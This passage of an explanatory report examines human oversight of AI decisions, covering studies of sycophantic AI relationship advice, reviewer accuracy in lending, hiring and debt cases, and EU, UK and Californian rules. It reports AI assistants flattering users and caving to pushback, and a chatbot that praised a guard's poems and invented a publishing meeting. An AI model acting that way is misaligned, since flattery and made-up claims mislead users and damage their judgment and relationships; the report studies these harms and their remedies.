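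Access is another benefit. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that some users said they turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without an AI assistant, they might get no advice at all. Participants in the three-week study also felt better after flattering conversations than after neutral ones. This effect may not last, since Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

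### When the user is the only human in the loop

No professional reviews an AI assistant's relationship advice before the user receives it, whereas a hospital can ask a second radiologist to read a scan and a bank can ask an employee to reconsider a loan. There is also no institutional decision to appeal. The user knows that the adviser is a machine and can ignore its advice or stop using it, but the advice may have distorted the user's judgment. The partner may be affected just as much, but usually doesn't know about the conversation and can't correct the user's account.

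A company could employ people to review conversations about relationships, but strangers would then read some of the most private things users write. Automated monitoring is less intrusive, though Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. For example, a user's hundredth request for help with a message may look as harmless as the first.

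Flattering AI may make people less inclined to seek the second opinion that friends and relatives have traditionally provided. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral AI, then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. The flattering group felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18).

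### Design changes that researchers have tested

The simplest change is to warn users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

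The basic label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the AI slightly less, but neither clearly reduced their belief that they were right or made them more willing to repair the relationship. The results are compatible with a small benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. These findings weaken the case for laws that rely on disclosure, because people can know that an adviser flatters them and still be influenced by it.

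Other changes on the user's side have not worked much better. Cheng and colleagues found that neither making a reply sound more machine-like nor telling people that it came from AI reduced its influence on their judgments. Letting users choose a style doesn't solve the problem either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. These participants were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

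Changing the assistant itself looks more promising. Anthropic studied conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often when discussing relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic therefore created artificial relationship conversations with similar pushback to train newer models. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles for the assistant.

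Anthropic tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

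Anthropic changed other things between the two models, so it doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. A Claude model judged which answers were sycophantic, and it could share blind spots with the models it judged. The test also didn't measure whether users made better decisions or regretted fewer messages. Anthropic suggests studying this by interviewing people after they have received advice.

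## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications, 50 of them wrongly. A human reviewer checks them all. She corrects 30% of the errors, or 15 decisions, but she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct refusals, which adds 19 new errors. The lender now has 54 wrong decisions instead of 50.

Let *e* be the share of machine decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. The error rate after review is

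e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

and it is lower than before only if

c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

Put another way, more than half of her changes must be right. In the example, only 15 of 34 were. The requirement becomes stricter as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | *c* must exceed *f* by a factor of | Highest *f* at which a reviewer who catches 30% of errors breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
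| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

The formula counts all errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. In the example, 15 people get loans they should have had, and 19 get loans they will struggle to repay. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an unwise loan (19 ÷ 15), the review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors.

### Experiments on hiring, lending and debt

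The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The experiment had three steps:

1. Members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work, and decided how much of a loan to return.
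2. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had worked or how much a chosen borrower had repaid.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the bias by nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. Professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

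Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. They rejected much of its useful advice but still adopted some of its bias. In interviews afterwards, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a similar effect with 528 people who screened CVs. Each participant saw two white men, two equally qualified men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. Participants chose three of the five to interview, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They showed little racial bias without AI suggestions, but largely copied a biased AI's preferences unless the bias was obvious. The advice swayed some participants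 even though they thought it was poor. This matters because 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review, according to a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

Reviewers did better in a study of debt cases in Los Angeles. If someone who is sued over a debt does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, but its staff must first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students 12 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw a language model's recommendations with quotations from the case file. The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most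 of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that students without AI avoided.

One of their tasks shows why a reviewer's catch rate is not enough to measure accuracy. Creditors had asked for more than they were entitled to in 18 of 204 reviews. Students without AI spotted 11 of these, and students with AI spotted 17. But students with AI also rejected about 9% of the 186 valid requests, compared with 7% for students without AI, so overall accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%.

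### How people with AI compare with either alone

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. In one of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When people chose between fixed options, as a loan reviewer does, the second difference was −0.27.

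These experiments mostly predate current language models. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers had AI agents collect and analyse experiments on generative AI, and checked samples of the agents' work. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure means that the better one alone would beat the combination in about 60% of random comparisons. It is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

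In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When people were better than the AI at the task, giving them the final say produced better results than either achieved alone (0.46). When the AI was better, their involvement made its results worse (−0.54). The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of those experiments and in three parts of the debt study.

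| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81 | 73 | 90 | +17 |
| Debt: date of last payment | 78 | 87 | 88 | +1 |
| Debt: debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 | +3 |
| Debt: amount requested | 90 | 93 | 91 | −2 |

The AI was equally accurate on hotel reviews and birds, so the difference came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, reviewers are least useful in the situation Bainbridge described, where the machine does the task better than they do.

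The debt study is a partial exception. The AI did better than students working alone on all seven requirements. Students using the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six, but these differences were not statistically significant. The quotations may have helped, since confirming a date on a given page is easier than finding it in a long file.

### What makes review better or worse

Time is the most obvious constraint. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on a debt case with about 55 pages of documents, or just over four seconds a page. Research assistants who checked the same requirements carefully took 14 minutes. At that pace, the court would need about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000 to review up to 30,000 requests. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. These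 attorneys had no AI to defer to, so automation bias cannot explain why they missed the defects. A reviewer who uses AI and has too little time faces both problems. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, AI advice had more influence under time pressure.

A large caseload also makes the work dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of mistakes they expected the AI to make.

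Correcting a machine's answer can take more effort than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a mistake accepted more wrong answers. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate. A bank that requires written reasons only when staff disagree with a machine's score may therefore get fewer corrections, even if it rewards accuracy. It could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons when they agree.

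The order in which reviewers see information also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on product reviews, AI summaries influenced people's opinions more when they came before other users' reviews than after. The order effect was 0.25 for attitudes and 0.22 for intention to buy, on measures of how far people moved in the direction of what they had read. The influence of the users' reviews did not depend on the order.

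An organisation can make reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's answer. Green (2021) says in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such "cognitive forcing" can improve decisions. It gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the machine's, but removes much of the time saving because the reviewer has to do the whole task. A lender could use it for a random sample of cases and for the largest loans.

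Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. The type of explanation probably matters. The Joint Research Centre's professionals could see how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, but its bias still influenced them. Knowing what the AI counted did not tell them whether a particular applicant would work well. The law students, by contrast, could use quotations to check the AI's answer against evidence it had not produced.

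### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The four conditions that the EDPS relies on come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk. A person can reliably do this only if all four hold:

- Causal power: the reviewer can change the outcome. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a form for objections that nobody reads.
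- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the available actions to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. If the allegations about Cigna's PxDx system are true, its doctors could not have had such knowledge after one second.
- Self-control: the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so monotonous that anyone's attention would drift.
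- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A loan reviewer may have the authority to approve an application, the applicant's bank statements and an hour to read them, but if her bonus falls with every loan that defaults, she has little reason to overturn a borderline applicant's rejection. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must both hire the best candidates and oversee the fairness of the software that ranks them. The professionals who put their company's interests first had the same problem.

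Training can support all four conditions, particularly if it shows reviewers the system's mistakes. Holding reviewers accountable has less predictable effects, because it can make them more careful but also more afraid of being blamed for overriding the system.

The conditions are a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. They argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that a person who lacks any of these is not. People's feelings seem to follow the same pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which a drone crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

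### False security and misplaced blame

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, because they follow bad advice from the algorithms and override good advice. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the people who chose the system to those who operate it.

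Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an obviously incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but the department's leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. A reviewer who rejected every match would have cut the error rate from 96% to 4%. Human review can therefore greatly reduce a system's errors and still be a poor reason to use the system.

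Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 let judges consider a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any.

He does not conclude that governments should remove the human reviewers. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also calls for testing. It reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. An organisation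 could run such a test by mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's normal work. The cases would need to include correct decisions as well as errors, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

In *Humanwashing* (2026), Ben Wilson, Matimba Swana and colleagues extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to an operator, whose instructions go back to the machine. A loan decision usually has no such return path, and people can't tell from the phrase what the reviewer sees or can change. Wilson and colleagues advise people who hear it to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim.

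These questions are useful, but the 2024 meta-analysis does not support the paper's inference that better AI models may lead to poorer outcomes. The losses in that analysis are relative to the AI working alone. Compared with people working alone, those who had help from a superior AI gained more than average (0.74). An organisation that gives a good model to previously unaided staff will therefore usually make better decisions, even if the model would do better alone.

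### The case for keeping human review

Human reviewers do sometimes correct machine errors. The Parliament Magazine notes that child welfare experts in the UK corrected bad algorithmic advice, and Green cites an American evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Averages across experiments are also a poor guide to unusual cases, in which a reviewer may have information that the software lacks. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, considers human judgment indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

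The lender in the opening example could use this by reviewing fewer applications. Suppose it sends the reviewer only the 100 most doubtful refusals, which contain 30 of the 50 errors. If she performs as before, she corrects 9 errors and adds between 1 and 2, leaving about 42. Her review now reduces the number of errors instead of increasing it, and she has ten times as long for each case. The benefit depends on how well the software identifies doubtful decisions, and she never sees the other 20 errors.

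Appeals can find some of those 20, because an applicant often knows what the software missed. For example, her income may have fallen for three months while she recovered from an accident, and she is now back at work. Green objects that appeals leave people to seek a remedy after the decision has harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for accurate software, but they give reviewers information that is missing from the machine's data.

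A hearing also has a value that error rates do not measure. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. Someone who has lost a home or a course of treatment may reasonably want a person to listen to her account and answer her questions, even if the decision stands. The hearing is only a courtesy, however, unless the listener has the power to change the decision.

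Review can also make a particular person answerable for a decision, which software cannot be. Green fears that this person will become a scapegoat. But Sterz and colleagues allow for several people to be responsible for the same outcome, so a reviewer's responsibility does not excuse the managers who bought the system, set her caseload and decided what she could see. If they gave her four seconds a page, they bear most of the responsibility for what she missed.

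## Laws and proposals for meaningful human involvement

The organisation that uses an AI system usually decides how many cases its reviewers handle, what information they see and what happens to them if they disagree with the system. A law that only requires a human reviewer leaves all these choices to the organisation. The EU's AI Act regulates some of them, but its main duties for credit scoring and medicine do not apply yet.

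### How the EU AI Act treats a credit score

The Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the duties work as follows:

1. The provider checks whether the model is high-risk. Annex III to the Act, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, except to detect fraud.
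2. The provider designs the model so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.
3. The bank chooses the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".
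4. The bank tells applicants that it uses the model, even if the model only assists a human decision.
5. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the bank to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision, according to RGPD's *Article 86*.

A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. AlgoSoc warns that operators may use such exceptions too freely, which would deprive the people affected of their right to an explanation. Credit scoring is better protected than most uses because a credit score is a profile. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

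Articles 14 and 26 cover causal power and epistemic access well, two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. They do much less about exhaustion or conflicting incentives. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves the bank free to organise its own resources. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, but it sets no required number of reviewers for loans or scans.

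Article 86 may add little for ordinary borrowers, because it applies only where other EU law does not give the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already entitle them to explanations. Article 86 could matter more to someone whose life insurer uses AI to set the price, another use that Annex III lists.

### The dates after July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current timetable. It is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. The duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for medical devices and other regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies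 not to count on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on when technical standards are ready.

Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties. If a bank starts using a scoring model in November 2027, the duties will not apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider could still sell an unchanged version to other banks in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The exemption gives lenders a reason to keep an old model, although most will eventually have to replace one that predicts repayment poorly.

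The starting date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave in a consumer manual. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no scoring model is legally high-risk before then.

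### Medical devices and dating apps

Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include dating. It covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The only relationships it mentions are those at work. A dating app could still use a high-risk technique. For example, if its AI matchmaker inferred users' emotions from their voices, that part of the service would be high-risk as emotion recognition.

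| | Credit score | Software that reads scans | Dating app's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Yes, as a listed use | Usually, as a medical device | No |
| Oversight duties start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | None |
| Duty to tell the person under Article 26 | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Yes, but the starting date is unclear | No | No |

The middle column has gaps because the duties to inform and explain cover only Annex III uses. From 2028 a hospital will need competent staff to oversee software that reads mammograms, but the Act will not require it to tell patients that software read theirs. The EU may also reduce the manufacturer's duties, including those in Article 14, where medical-device law already gives equal protection. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases, but it cannot use this power to remove the hospital's duty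 to assign competent overseers.

Annex III does cover AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. A European version of Medicare's WISeR pilot would probably be covered. According to an example from the European Commission, software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not covered, provided its output does not influence who gets the service.

Dating companies must obey the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. Legal 500 gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national regulators received their enforcement powers in August 2026, although some countries may still need to set up the responsible authority.

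The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If OkCupid repeated its experiment in Europe today, the false match scores would be deceptive, and some users would write to people they would otherwise have ignored. But a few wasted messages are probably not significant harm, and a simple matching formula might not count as AI. Ordinary ranking that favours popular users is even less likely to fall under the ban.

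The Digital Omnibus helps dating services that want to check for discrimination, though it does not require them to check. A company like Breeze, which had no data on its users' ethnicity, may now process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough, and must delete the data afterwards.

### British and Californian definitions of human involvement

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers should take an active part, have the authority and competence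 to reject a recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as other relevant factors.

California's privacy regulator put its test into its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A human is involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
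- have the authority to make or change the decision.

Suppose Priya reviews applications for an online lender. She sees only a credit score, has one minute per file and may change any result. Her review would probably fail the British test because she cannot consider the input data, and the Californian test because she cannot analyse the other relevant information. Her authority to change the result does not help, because she has nothing to base a change on.

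If the human reviewer's involvement is not meaningful, the decision counts as automated, which gives the applicant additional rights. In Britain, the lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let him comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. In California, the lender must notify him beforehand and generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. However, California's privacy statute exempts personal information that is subject to the main federal law on financial privacy, so many ordinary loans fall outside the state's rules.

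Suppose the lender shows Priya the applicant's bank statements but still gives her one minute per file. The lender could claim that she now meets the Californian test, since the rules set no minimum time. A British regulator could reply that her review is a token gesture, but British law sets no minimum either. The number of decisions she changes would be better evidence. At 480 files a day, she reviews about 9,600 in a month of 20 working days, and if she changed only three decisions, she was probably not analysing much.

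Both laws also give lenders an incentive to provide only enough human involvement to pass the test. If Priya's involvement just passes, the lender no longer owes the applicant the safeguards for automated decisions, even if she is still too rushed to help him. The Consumer Credit Directive and Colorado's law partly avoid this problem by covering systems that contribute to a human decision.

### Appeals that are easy to use

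Several proposals put less weight on routine review. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give people a right to challenge significant AI decisions. An insurer could make challenges easy by putting an appeal button on each refusal, showing the patient the records it used and sending the case to someone who had not seen it. Medicare Advantage already requires a plan that upholds its own refusal on appeal to send the case automatically to an independent reviewer.

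The extra work for insurers would be noticeable but not prohibitive. KFF's figures imply about 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, of which patients appealed 11.5%. If easier procedures raised that share to 50%, insurers would receive about 1.6 million more appeals. At half an hour each, these would take nearly 800,000 hours a year, or the work of about 440 full-time employees across the industry. Complicated cases would take longer.

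The main objection to appeals is that they help only people who know something went wrong. A woman whose profile a dating app never shows to anyone gets no refusal that she could appeal, and neither does a patient whose cancer the software missed.

### Audits of outcomes and reversal rates

Audits can find errors that nobody appealed. Green wants institutions to justify their algorithms and test human oversight before relying on it, an argument that *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) also discusses. For prior authorization, publishing reversal rates, as Stacie Sutter proposes, would be a start, but these rates cover only appealed cases. An auditor could also review a random sample of cases that were not appealed.

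Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 1,000 and 800 of those appeals succeed. On these figures alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. An auditor then re-examines 400 of the 9,000 unappealed denials and finds that 80, or 20%, were wrong. This suggests about 1,800 wrongful denials among the 9,000 and 2,600 in total, an error rate of 26%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points for sampling error. At an hour per file, the audit takes 400 hours.

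Lending is harder to audit, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender can approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it then loses money on those who default.

One objection is that companies can evade or manipulate audits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found them on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. Employers could decide whether the law covered their tools, so those without published audits were not necessarily breaking it. Reversal rates are also poor targets, since an insurer can lower its rate by rejecting more appeals. The random sample avoids this problem if the insurer does not choose or control the auditor.

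### A duty of loyalty to the user

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not use people's data or design their products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. OkCupid would have breached such a duty by showing false scores, whatever its terms of use allowed. The duty would also apply to a company whose AI assistant flattered users to keep them talking, even if they enjoyed it.

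Loyalty to users can cost a company revenue. Bumble would lose about $250 for each paying user who found a partner after three months instead of twelve. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019, against the related idea of "information fiduciaries". They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of its users.

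A duty of loyalty is also difficult to apply to dating, because the service would owe it to both people in a match. For example, Anna may want her agent to write to Ben, who does not want to hear from it. The duty fits lending even less well, since a bank and an applicant openly have different interests. It could still forbid the bank to mislead applicants or to use their data against them for unrelated purposes.

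### The right to a non-AI route

Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse AI in medicine. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) extended the idea to other fields, proposing that people be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate". In lending, an employee who had not seen the AI's score would assess the application on the same terms.

If 3% of 100,000 applicants chose this route and each assessment took an hour, the lender would need about two full-time employees. If few people used it, the cost per case would be high because the lender would still have to keep its staff trained. Applicants with low scores would also be the most likely to choose it, so the lender might start to treat the choice as a warning sign, and the law would have to forbid this for the right to be real.

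In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argued that human decisions are not reliably better than machine ones, and he preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Such a right would serve an applicant who mainly wants an accurate result, but not one who objects to assessment by a machine or who has circumstances that no model records.

### Designing support that preserves skill and values

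Most of these proposals protect people after a system has been built, but *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) starts with the design. It focuses on the person who uses AI advice, whether a doctor deciding about someone else or a user deciding about their own life. It distinguishes between two things that advice can damage, the skill to make informed judgments in a particular field and the ability to form one's own values.

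One proposal for protecting users' skills is to tell them when the system is likely to be wrong. A radiologist can see when a patient's movement has made a scan less reliable, but AI usually gives no comparable sign that its output may be wrong. Software could warn a loan officer that an applicant is unlike the people in its training data, or point to facts that it ignores. For example, NarxCare, a US system that estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction, may count painkillers that someone bought for a pet, and a second program could flag prescriptions from vets.

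They also advise against giving a person and an AI the same task and asking the person to correct the AI. In a Swedish study of mammography, a radiologist and an AI read scans independently, so the radiologist kept practising the whole task. When people have to share a task with AI, they should regularly do it alone, as pilots practise flying without automation.

Buijsman and colleagues base their concern about values partly on an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people wrote about social media with an AI that was biased for or against it. The participants' own opinions moved towards the AI's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people cannot judge whether a new value suits them if they do not notice the change. They recommend both systems that adapt to users' values and "positive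 friction", such as a pause for users to consider what matters to them.

They acknowledge that the warnings and the friction need more testing. People could get used to clicking away frequent warnings, and the labels in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment barely reduced the influence of flattering AI. An AI that adapts to a user's values might also become more flattering. Good design can't help much if the institution punishes people for disagreeing with the AI. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk losing their licence, which discourages them from acting on any warning that the system is wrong.

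### Protecting the capacity to make life-shaping choices

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on oversight concentrates on the operator and neglects the person whose future is at stake. Ji also argues that recourse starts too late, because it covers how people can reach a goal, such as a loan, but not how they came to want it.

Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of "big decisions", which change a person and are hard to reverse. Someone who *opts* recognises the choice as their own and is aware of the life they are giving up. Someone who *drifts* enters a new life through small steps without noticing the commitment. AI can make drifting feel like opting. For example, a woman may accept an AI matchmaker's introduction, then its suggestion to move in together, and later its advice to leave her job and follow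 her partner abroad, agreeing to each step without ever considering the whole change.

One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems for months, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and sent him to a meeting it had invented. Correcting the false information would not make up for his lost time and hope.

Ji therefore wants to protect "meta-capacity", the socially supported ability to form, test and revise possible futures. This leads to three requirements:

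- *Existential honesty* means admitting what a prediction cannot settle. An AI may estimate whether two people will stay together, but not what the relationship will come to mean to them.
- *Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's circumstances. Someone with savings and trusted friends can recover from bad career advice more easily than someone with neither.
- *Counterfactual reparation* means repairing lost alternatives when advice fails, by keeping records of its assumptions and offering second chances.

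This account explains a harm that the other proposals don't cover, but it would be hard to turn into law. Ji offers no measure of meta-capacity, and a court would struggle to establish how a person would otherwise have lived. Every serious choice closes off others, and parents and teachers also make some futures look more attractive. Existential honesty is the easiest requirement to apply, because a developer can test whether an assistant presents uncertain advice as settled.

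### The case against broad duties

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. On this view, the July changes are largely cosmetic and have only bought the EU more time. The EU admits that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than it expected. It also relaxed the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly to spare smaller companies. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

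Human review can make a cheap service expensive. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spends five minutes on a prescription, the check costs $12.50, more than three times Doctronic's $4 fee. Some patients would then go without the service. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that review can also cause harmful delays in emergencies. They recommend oversight in proportion to risk, with human approval of individual decisions where errors could do serious harm and monitoring where the risk is low. Utah's staged review follows a similar principle, but it relaxes as evidence accumulates.

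Human review can also bring back prejudice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals were biased even without AI, and Howell and colleagues found that banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating. A lender that lets employees overturn a model's refusals may undo some of that gain. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 equally strong applications from each of two groups, and employees overturn 6% of the refusals in one group and 3% in the other. The first group gets 60 extra loans and the second gets 30, even if the model treated both groups identically. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the rates at which employees overturn refusals in each group, as well as the model's scores.
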